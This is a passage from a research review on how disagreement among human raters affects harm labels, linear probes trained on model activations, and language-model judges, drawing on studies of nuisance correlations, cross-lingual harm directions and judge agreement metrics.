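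If raters differ in their values, view one means using the majority's values, and view four means using the values of whoever writes the standard. View two can describe several sets of values, and view three can establish which facts the raters agree on. None of these views determines whether the chatbot should send the fasting reply.

No study has yet measured how much each cause contributes to disagreement about harm. Chew and colleagues' statistical method could help, but they tested it on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The best evidence on harm labels is that detailed instructions greatly increase agreement, and that trained people can hold firm and incompatible standards, as the interviews with psychiatrists show. A researcher who plans to train a probe could go back to a few dozen raters and ask about the texts they disagreed on most. These interviews would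 cost little compared with collecting the labels, and they would show whether to correct the data, rewrite the question or train more than one probe.

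## Does a probe trained on harm labels find harm?

A probe trained on harm labels can classify every held-out text correctly and also measure something other than harm, or other than what the raters mean by it. This can happen even after the researcher has interviewed the raters, corrected their mistakes, rewritten the form and trained the probe on the new labels.

### Two scores with perfect accuracy

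Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves this with a short example. Let T be 1 if a text has the property the researcher is looking for and 0 if it doesn't. Let N be 1 or 0 for some other property that often accompanies it, which Klein calls a nuisance. Now compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1

In the diet example, T could be dangerous advice and N a mention of religion. With α = 0.4, four invented replies get these scores:

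| Reply | T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a daily walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a daily walk after evening prayers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fast for five days | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast for five days before a religious festival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Both scores rank the two dangerous replies above the two harmless ones, so both have an AUROC of 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, both classify every reply correctly. Yet adding a mention of religion raises s₂ by 0.4 and leaves s₁ unchanged. Testing more texts of these four kinds would not reveal this difference. To find it, the researcher has to hold the danger constant and change only whether the reply mentions religion.

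The extra 0.4 doesn't put any safe reply above a dangerous one here, because danger is all or nothing. If danger came in degrees, a reply with a danger of 0.5 and a mention of religion would score 0.9, above a reply with a danger of 0.8 and no mention of religion. A nuisance can therefore reorder the borderline cases, which are the ones raters disagree about, even if it leaves the clear cases in order.

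### Changing only the gender

Klein also measured how much this matters in real models. In one experiment, Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B to distinguish short biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the training data, 90 percent of the surgeons were men and 90 percent of the nurses were women, close to the actual shares of 85 and 91 percent in the collection of biographies.

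A language model then rewrote the test biographies, changing the person's first name, pronouns and other gendered words but nothing else. Two language models checked the 1,561 rewritten pairs, and Klein kept the 93 percent that both accepted. The measure of interest was:

shift = (average change in score when only gender changes) / (average surgeon score − average nurse score)

A shift of 0 means gender makes no difference on average, and a shift of 1 means changing the gender moves the score as far as changing the occupation would. The shift for s₂ in the table is 0.4.

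Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes to Qwen2.5-7B, using different layers, methods and settings. Of these, 65 were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. But their shifts ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, so a researcher who picked one of them by its AUROC could easily get a probe several times more sensitive to gender than another of the 65.

The effect depended more on the training data than on any natural link between the two properties. In real product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in complaints and praise. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words appeared mostly in complaints, the probes for negative sentiment began responding to them, with a median shift of 0.12 to 0.17. Negations such as "not" are more common in real complaints, but the median shift for negations under the same training conditions was only 0.05 to 0.06.

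When the training data contained no correlation between the two properties, the shift in the biographies and product reviews shrank to within 0.08 of zero. In the restaurant reviews, Klein probed for opinions of the service and edited opinions of the food. The shift there still reached 0.28 for some of the most accurate Qwen probes, perhaps because the model's directions for good service and good food are close together.

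Researchers can reduce the problem without editing any texts. Klein removed the directions associated with gender before fitting some of the probes, and selected probes by their performance on male nurses and female surgeons, who don't fit the usual association between gender and occupation. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average shift from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered AUROC by only 0.002. But this method requires gender labels, which researchers can collect only after they think of gender as a possible problem.

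### Changing only the religion

Gender and surgery are not closely related to harm. Klein's most relevant test used news comments that people had rated for toxicity, and treated mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance variable. A program replaced these groups with Christians or straight people in some comments, and replaced "Christian" with "Muslim" in others.

When toxicity and mentions of these groups mostly occurred together in the training data, the most accurate probes had large shifts, 0.24 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 to 0.50 in Gemma 2. These probes also tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither. With balanced training data, the shift fell to between 0.04 and 0.08.

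The toxicity results are weaker evidence than the biographies, because the two checking models accepted only 13 percent of the swaps in one direction and 29 percent in the other. Swapping the group often changes what a comment claims. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple means something different if the couple is straight. Klein therefore reports these results only in an appendix.

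The rejected swaps also show a problem that the biographies don't have. One checking model rated every comment as equally toxic after mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people were replaced, while the other did so for only 45 percent. People could disagree in the same way. Someone who thinks an insult to a persecuted minority does more harm than the same insult to a majority would count the group as part of the harm, and removing the group's influence from the probe would make it worse by that person's standard.

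### How raters' associations enter a probe

In Klein's experiments, the labels were fixed and the choice of training texts created the misleading correlation. Raters can also create one if they share an association, such as between a dialect and offensiveness. Suppose they label 5 percent of harmless posts in standard English offensive, but 20 percent of equally harmless posts in African American English. A probe that slightly raises the scores of posts in African American English will match these labels better than one that ignores dialect.

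Testing the probe on held-out labels can't reveal this, because the same raters produced them. The probe's accuracy on those labels rises when it learns to associate one dialect with harm. Including equal numbers of posts in each dialect wouldn't help either, since the raters would still judge one dialect more strictly. A researcher could find the association by rewriting posts from one dialect into the other and checking whether the probe's score changes, ideally with speakers of both dialects confirming that the meaning stays the same.

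Klein did not test biased labels of this kind, so the size of the effect in harm probes is unknown. But in Sap and colleagues' research, conservative raters rated inoffensive posts in African American English as more offensive than other raters did. A probe trained mainly on their labels could learn this bias as part of what it detects as "offensive".

### Alarming words and sentence form

Harm probes can also pick up simpler associations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out texts from the same collections. But a program that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 percent accurate too.

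The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests in a different form, the probes correctly classified at least 83 percent of them as harmless in the two collections tested. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase the requests in collections of harmful prompts.

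This fits Klein's explanation. The harmful and harmless examples came from different collections with different styles, so a probe could succeed by detecting style instead of harm. The experiment shows only that these training texts did little to make the probe rely on a representation of harm; the model may still have one. Park and colleagues avoided the problem by matching the wording of each harmful request to that of a harmless one.

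Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a training set that makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting alarming words. The set contrasts requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with requests to kill a person. Probes in four models beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, which is good evidence that they detected more than alarming words.

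Tsatsos then applied the same probes to requests from other sources. The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank in some models, to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that sound harmful but that their source labels harmless. People may disagree about some of these requests, so some flags may not be mistakes. Even so, the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

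### Fifty-five categories and one main direction

A probe that responds to looks as well as harm could still be detecting a single concept of harm imperfectly. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is such a concept by training separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe gave a direction, and they asked how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy.

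Fifty-five arrows could point 55 different ways or all lie near one line. The team stacked the probes' weights into a table and computed its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The square σ₁² is the part of the arrows' total squared length that lies along the line that fits them best, σ₂² is the part along the next best line perpendicular to it, and so on. The effective dimension is:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

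In every layer but one, K was 1. A single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the total squared length.

Shah and colleagues then steered the model by subtracting a multiple of this main direction from its activations while it answered 100 harmful requests. A guard model classified 89 percent of the answers as safe without steering and 100 percent with strong steering. Strong steering also slightly lowered the steered model's score on a general knowledge test. In a Qwen2 model, steering reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them.

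So the direction affects what the model writes, but it is less clear that it represents harmfulness, because steering towards refusal would also make answers safer. Removing the direction entirely, instead of pushing the activations away from it, raised the share of safe answers only from 89 to 91 percent, and removing all 55 directions did no better. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse by adding their harmfulness direction, whereas this team subtracted its own. This team's calculation doesn't determine the sign of its main direction, so the two results may not conflict, but they are hard to compare.

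There are several reasons to doubt that the 55 probes share a concept of harm:

- Each probe learned from only ten harmful requests in its category and ten ordinary instructions. All 55 could have used whatever distinguishes the two sources, such as their phrasing.
- The words that scored highest for weapons included "Talal", "Halifax", "the" and "spokesman". Nine of the top ten words were the same for data theft, although the two lists came from different layers.
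- When the researchers sorted the probes into groups by their weights, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance.
- Average accuracy fell from 0.90 on similar texts to 0.65 on texts from other sources.

The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were nearly as accurate, at about 87 percent, so a probe's original direction can't have contained everything that distinguishes the harmful requests.

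Kinds of harm could still differ even if the true effective dimension were 1. Suppose each of the 55 directions is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a distinct part of length 0.2, with all of these parts perpendicular to one another. The shared direction then accounts for about 96 percent of the total squared length, so K is 1 even though every category has a distinct part. Park and colleagues' results for hate showed that such parts can matter.

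### Bombs, candles and the word "morally"

One researcher tested the effect of sentence form more directly in an experiment posted on a web forum. The researcher wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set paired a harmful topic with a harmless one, such as bombs and candles, and included a request and a statement of fact about each. The researcher measured where the sentences fell along a single direction in nine models.

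Excluding the variation explained by other factors, sentence form accounted for 64% of the variation in scores and harmful content for 8% (measured by partial eta squared). In most sets, the harmless topic scored slightly higher than the harmful one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the request about a candle scored 0.957 and the one about a bomb scored 0.944.

The researcher's choice of direction limits what we can conclude from this. The direction came from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from labels of harm, so it may have little to do with the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal. The test also used only 20 sets, and its models ranged from 82 million to eight billion parameters. A second direction, computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, also varied mostly with sentence form. But changing the form may move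 activations much further than changing the topic does. In that case, a probe couldn't reliably compare requests with statements, but it could still rank requests against each other.

A more carefully controlled study concerns moral judgment instead of harm. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) located parts of 14 language models that seemed to handle moral questions. They then tested these parts on 227 pairs of phrases, which five people had helped to validate. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in manners, prudence, beauty or the quality of an argument.

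When the prompt contained the word "morally", the parts of the models that influenced their moral judgments influenced the other kinds of judgment just as much. Without that word, those parts influenced the other kinds slightly more than the moral ones. Sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". The models represented which kind of standard applied, but this had only a small effect on their verdicts. By analogy, a direction that separates harmful texts from harmless ones might separate bad things from good things in general. A researcher could check by testing it on ugly murals and weak arguments, which are bad but hurt nobody.

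### Harm in other languages

A single concept of harm should also work across languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reported that a multilingual model detects harm in much the same way in different languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, obtained a very different result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the average activations of safe requests from those of unsafe ones, once in English and once in each African language, and calculated how much of the English direction the other language retained:

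retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

If the share were 100 percent, unsafe requests in another language would move the activations as far along the English direction as unsafe requests in English do. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with seven or eight billion parameters, the share was below 10 percent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent. Results were similar for literal translations and for requests that native speakers had adapted to local culture.

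These results are evidence against a universal direction in small models, but they don't show that speakers of Twi and English mean different things by harm. The models may understand Twi poorly. Oppong and colleagues also call the English direction a refusal direction, and they measured it at the last token of the input, where it may reflect both harmfulness and the model's upcoming refusal. A probe trained on English labels could therefore fail in Twi even if everyone agreed on the labels.

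### A harmful request and a safe reply

Researchers also have to choose whether to detect harm in what a user asks or in what a model answers. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who asks Llama 3.1 for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe replies gives it 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful but the model declines it.

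The fasting example is closer to the opposite case. Asking how to lose weight before a wedding is harmless, and the raters disagree about the five-day fast in the reply. A probe for harmful requests could correctly give the prompt a low score, but that score would not help us judge the chatbot's advice.

Li and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt predict the safety of the reply quite well. On Llama 3.1, the AUROC was 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. In three other models, it was between 0.889 and 0.938 over all requests. The result for harmful requests alone rules out a probe that merely predicts an unsafe reply whenever the request is harmful.

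But the probe could still be detecting that the model is about to refuse, because most safe replies to plainly harmful requests are probably refusals, as in the example. Detecting refusals would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't help with the fasting reply, where the model doesn't refuse and people disagree about its answer.

Language models labeled the replies, so the probe predicts those models' judgments. Other researchers also use automated labels, since every experiment produces new replies that nobody has rated. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for instance, describes toxicity probes trained on labels from an automated classifier rather than directly from human raters, with a score of 0.5 or higher counting as toxic. If the classifier scores text too high because it contains certain words, the probe can learn to do the same.

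Data can easily contain accidental clues to the labels. In Li and colleagues' earlier data, the item numbers printed in some prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. The results above come from a later version that fixed the numbering and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the train/test split. In another of their tests, which gave Llama 3.1 different personas, the length of the reply alone predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.995.

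### Separate probes for separate groups

The most direct test of whether raters' disagreement carries over into a probe would be to train a separate probe on the harm labels from each group of raters and compare the probes. No study appears to have done this with a language model's activations.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that learns a list of numbers for each combination of rater traits and places raters who often disagree far apart. The model predicts labels for hate speech and toxicity, but the paper doesn't examine how a separate language model represents either. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varies which demographic groups supply the feedback used to train a model, but doesn't examine the trained model's representations.

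The closest evidence comes from a model simulating political groups. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using uncontroversial cases such as telling a supervisor the truth or lying about being sick. The probes were about 99 percent accurate. The researchers then prompted Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the unchanged probes to disputed actions on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions.

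For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the probes gave a median probability of "acceptable" between 3 and 21 percent under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and between 67 and 97 percent under the conservative persona. The probes remained accurate on the uncontroversial actions under both personas, so testing them only on clear cases would not have revealed the change.

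This suggests that a model can apply two standards using a single direction, with the instruction changing where the disputed actions fall along it. A researcher looking for several concepts of harm might therefore need to vary the prompt instead of the probe. A probe's classification of a disputed text may also depend on whose viewpoint the model has adopted, even if nobody has asked it to adopt one. When the model had no persona, the probes already classified nearly all the liberal positions as acceptable.

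However, the personas are not groups of raters. A language model predicted which positions each side would support, and Llama's output may exaggerate the differences between the parties. There is some evidence that these differences reflect real ones, since the changes in how the personas related concepts to one another correlated at 0.67 with the differences between word associations in real liberal and conservative texts.

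ModelCitizens would be a good starting point for studying real groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post. A researcher could train one probe on the members' ratings and one on the outsiders', using the same activations for both so that only the labels differ.

Comparing the two directions would not be enough. Suppose both groups have exactly the same concept, and each probe's weights consist of the true direction plus independent random error of the same length. The cosine between the probes will then be about 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which could look like a deep disagreement. Directions can also differ without much practical effect. Tsatsos found that further training of a base model rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe still worked about as well.

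The researcher should therefore check whether the members' probe predicts members' ratings of new posts better than the outsiders' probe does. To see how much two probes differ by chance, the researcher could divide the six ratings of each post at random and train a probe on each set. If the outsiders' probe ranks posts for members just as well and only needs a different cut-off, the groups disagree about degree. If it ranks them worse by more than chance would explain, the groups may mean different things by "toxic".

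Or one group's labels may reflect an association that the other's don't. For example, members and outsiders could share a concept of toxicity, but outsiders might also react to any mention of the group. Rewriting posts to change only that mention, as Klein did, would help separate the two explanations if members and outsiders could agree on which rewrites leave the harm unchanged.

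## Does a language-model judge settle the disagreement or hide it?

Three of the five raters called the fasting reply unsafe and two called it safe. A language-model judge that labels the reply "unsafe" could settle the dispute in three senses. It produces one answer, which a researcher can store. That answer may match the one that people give on average. The judge may also give the two dissenters a reason to accept the label.

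A language-model judge can produce one answer, or match the average opinion, without settling the disagreement. A coin toss also produces one answer, and people in the minority don't conclude from an accurate opinion poll that they were wrong. Football players accept a referee's decisions partly because they agreed to the rules before the match. They would be less likely to accept a referee who announced what most of the crowd thought.

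A judge usually gives the same text the same score, but it can give a different one on another run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Researchers can deal with it by running the judge several times and keeping the most common answer. It is harder to establish whether a judge matches people. Researchers usually collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one label, and count how often the judge gives the same label. This test can mislead in several ways.

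### When both labels seem reasonable

A single rater can be torn between two labels. The fasting reply might seem unsafe if teenagers could read it and safe if only healthy adults could, and the form doesn't specify who the readers are. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can choose the wrong judge because their forms make torn raters pick one label. The paper compares this forced choice with a form on which raters tick every label that could reasonably apply. It calls the ticked labels a response set.

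In an invented example, researchers show the fasting reply to 100 people and ask two judges about it 100 times each, using both forms.

| | Only "unsafe" is reasonable | Only "safe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Unsafe" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

When people who accept both labels have to choose one, they give the reply the benefit of the doubt and pick "safe". Judge A accepts both labels as often as people do, but picks "unsafe" when it has to choose. Judge B never accepts both. Under forced choice, judge B matches people perfectly and judge A is 30 points off, so the usual test favours judge B.

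Suppose a developer wants to block every reply that at least 40 percent of people could reasonably call unsafe. The fasting reply qualifies at 50 percent, because 20 percent accept only "unsafe" and another 30 percent accept both labels. Judge A's figure is also 50 percent, so the developer would correctly block the reply. With judge B's figure of 20 percent, the developer would let it through.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare how often each label appears in the response sets. For people and for judge A, the shares are 0.5 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe". For judge B, they are 0.2 and 0.8. The squared differences from people's shares add up to 0 for judge A and (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 for judge B, so judge A does better on this measure.

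Forced-choice answers alone can't reveal the problem. The 80 people who chose "safe" might all have been torn, or none of them might have been. The team proves that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the form tells torn raters what to do. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

The size of the problem depends on β, which in a safety task is the share of people choosing "safe" who would also have accepted "unsafe". In the example, β is 30/80, or 0.375. Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for language-model judges by asking them about each item ten times on each form. For the toxicity of news comments, β ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for people's β.

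In the published experiments, with 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual tests could select judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first in the usual test for toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But if people's β was 0.3, Mistral Small's decisions about which comments to block were the most consistent with people's, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did about 30 percent worse.

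This reversal depends on an assumption about people that nobody has tested. The researchers note that the two judges closest to the human ratings both had a β above 0.3, but a model's β is weak evidence about people's. They also assume the same β for every item in a task, although people are probably torn more often about diets than about bombs. Collecting the missing data would not require many items, since in their experiments, estimating β from 100 items with both kinds of answer worked almost as well as knowing it exactly.

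A judge that reports response sets leaves the disagreement unsettled, because someone still has to choose the 40 percent cut-off. Guerdan and colleagues want the judge's user to choose it, since a moderator and a researcher may want to treat doubtful items differently.

### Judges that agree with one another

Researchers who distrust a single language-model judge often add others and are reassured when they agree. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agreement can be trusted. They used 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, each of which had been scored by three people and five language models. They calculated the average correlation between the scores of two people, of two models, and of a model and a person.

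| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 and 66 percent as much as people agreed with one another. On task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check, the figure was 88 percent. A researcher who measured only the agreement among judges would not have seen how much they differed from people.

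The same correlations explain why adding judges can't close the gap. Averaging many scores removes the quirks of individual judges and people, and leaves what each side has in common. If all judges are about equally similar to one another, and all people are too, the averages of two very large panels would correlate at:

(judge with person) / √(judge with judge × person with person) = 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58

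A panel of judges can therefore agree with people somewhat better than one judge, but even an enormous panel's agreement would not exceed 0.58 on linguistic acceptability, 0.67 on hallucinations and 0.83 on task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise report that panels of judges converged on the judges' shared standard rather than people's.

Further training did little to change that standard. The team trained three open models on human ratings from a second collection, of health advice. Before training, the models' scores covered only about a third of the human spread, and afterward they slightly exceeded it. But the models ranked the answers only slightly more as people did. The angle between their scores and people's, where 90 degrees means no relation, fell from 87.7 to 87.1 degrees.

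None of these rubrics measures harm, and "hallucinations" fits poorly among the subjective ones, since a rater can often check whether a claim is true. According to the paper, the difficult items involve matters such as affordability, access to care and unnecessary medical treatment. A judgment about the fasting reply could depend on similar considerations, so the result is still relevant to harm.

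### Do judges beat people on disputed items?

Some researchers have reported that judges do better than people on the items that people dispute. If so, researchers would have good reason to use a judge for replies like the one about fasting. But the comparison can favour a judge that has no skill.

Suppose raters A, B and C label many replies "safe" or "unsafe", and a researcher keeps only the replies on which A and B disagree. A and B now agree 0 percent of the time. C always matches exactly one of them, so C's average agreement with the two is 50 percent. C therefore seems to agree with people better than people agree with one another, even if C chose labels by tossing a coin. A language-model judge in C's place would get the same advantage.

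The way researchers combine ratings can also favour the judge. They often compare the judge with the average of several people, but compare each person with another individual. An average is easier to match because it contains fewer personal quirks. On Mukherjee and colleagues' task-quality rubric, comparing the judges with the three raters' average raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which would have put it above the correlation of 0.474 between two people.

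*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both problems in three collections of ratings from software engineering. For a matched human baseline, it compares each person with the median of the other raters, so that people face roughly the same target as the judge. It then sorts the items by how far people agreed on them.

In one collection, six people rated how well 400 messages explained why a programmer had changed some code. On the half with the most disagreement, GPT-4's agreement with the combined rating was 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But a person whose ratings were left out of the combined rating reached 0.57 agreement with it. When three raters' ratings were used to pick the disputed messages and the other three's were used for the comparison, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

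For the second collection, of code summaries, the team had a person take the judge's place. GPT-4-turbo had appeared to lead by 0.43 on the most disputed summaries in ratings of content. A human rater given the same advantage led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's leads in the same comparison were smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

Across all items, the judges that performed best in earlier research scored below the matched human baseline in all nine comparisons, although two of the gaps were not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently outperform these older judges.

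Results for software may not carry over to harm, since Alipour and colleagues' models did about as well as held-out raters, or better, at judging offensiveness and hate speech. But that comparison covered whole datasets, so it is not evidence that language-model judges are especially good at judging disputed posts.

### Which people does a judge match?

A language-model judge can agree with one group of people much more than with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

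One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts couldn't predict the crowdworkers' ratings any better than the judge could. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but barely changed its correlation with the crowdworkers. It isn't clear why the two panels differed. Both had the same instructions, but only the experts saw one another's scores before a second round.

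Narayanan studied summary quality, but the same problem applies to safety labels. In DICES, for example, no judge could closely match both the specialists and the ordinary raters. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group of humans.

The evidence about demographic groups is more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on four datasets, two about toxicity, one about offensiveness and one about politeness. The study used three prompts for each dataset, collected about 75,000 labels and compared them with individual people's answers. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55. The models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness but less in the toxicity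 dataset that recorded race.

This conflicts in part with Alipour and colleagues' finding that models matched White raters better than Black raters. Brown and colleagues put all non-White raters into one group, which can hide differences that run in opposite directions. They also didn't test raters' beliefs, which often matter more. Still, their results are evidence against a large and consistent bias towards one race, gender or level of education.

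Disagreement among the raters predicted agreement with the models far better than demographics did, partly because no single label can match raters who disagree. For example, whichever label a judge gives the fasting reply, it can agree with at most three of the five raters.

### Can a model predict a split?

A judge would hide less of the disagreement if it estimated how many people would choose "unsafe" instead of choosing a label itself. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They focused on reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

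For each dataset, the team collected 200 items on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. The reasoning models predicted the vote shares better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of the comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. But asking ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their predictions, so the team suspects that the reasoning models did worse because of their training rather than because of reasoning itself.

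The results for hate speech alone are more mixed. These are the average errors when the models received no example posts:

| Models | 1,000 random posts | 200 disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answering at once | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary, thinking step by step | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The reasoning models did best on the random posts and ranked between the other models on the disputed ones. All the models made large errors. If the true share for the fasting reply is 0.6, an error of 0.22 means a prediction of 0.38 or 0.82. A prediction of 0.38 gets the majority wrong, and one of 0.82 makes the reply look like a fairly clear case.

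Ni and colleagues also read 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model accounted for people's different backgrounds. This may explain the results, but 40 posts are a small sample, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

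How a researcher asks the question matters more. Asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose a label worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On disputed items, the direct question did better in 98 percent of comparisons. Repeating the question mainly measures how consistent one model's answers are, which is different from polling ten people.

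Another approach is to train a model to be less confident when people disagree. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, argue that models become overconfident about disputed texts partly because developers train them on aggregated labels. Their model gives a label, an explanation and a confidence score. For two labels, part of its reward during training is:

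reward = 1 − |model's probability of "unsafe" − share of people who chose "unsafe"|

For the fasting reply, "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.6 earns the full reward of 1, and "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.95 earns 0.65. "Safe" with a confidence of 0.6 implies a 0.4 probability of "unsafe" and earns 0.8, which is more than the overconfident "unsafe" answer earns, even though "safe" is the minority view.

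Lu and colleagues tested the method on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, and report that it reduced overconfidence on borderline texts without making the labels less accurate. But the method needs several people's votes on each training text, so someone has to record the disagreement before the model can learn to reflect it.

### Disagreement among models as a warning

Researchers could also run several different models and look for texts on which they disagree. The best evidence for doing so comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). Nakamura, Tan and Yean took tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains moral rhetoric. They and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study, using identical instructions. The three researchers didn't discuss difficult cases with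 one another.

The models disagreed much more about the texts that divided people. The formula 2p(1 − p) measures disagreement among the models, where p is the share of models that apply the label. It gives 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they split. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

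These averages also show that the models can disagree only slightly on a text that divided people. The formula gives 0.26 when two of the 13 models dissent, which is about the average for such texts. A researcher who stored only the majority label would lose the record of that 11-to-two split. To use the models' disagreement as a warning that people may disagree, the researcher would have to send even texts with only two dissenting models to people.

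Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. This is good evidence, though from a single task, that vague instructions had caused much of the disagreement there.

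The researchers conclude that when a model and a careful person disagree, nobody should assume that the model is wrong. That is reasonable when both are applying a written rule to a parliamentary speech, but less convincing when the question is how people react to a text. If a researcher wants to know whether people who have recovered from an eating disorder would object to the fasting reply, the researcher needs to measure their answers, and a model that predicts different ones is wrong.

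Mukherjee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their judges agreed with one another but differed from people. Both patterns can occur together, because models may disagree when a text or an instruction is unclear and still agree about what matters most in an answer. A panel of models could then reveal disputes about wording but miss those about values. Researchers could test this on safety labels, where pairs of models have disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of texts, by counting the texts on which people disagree and the models don't.

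### Reasons to accept a label

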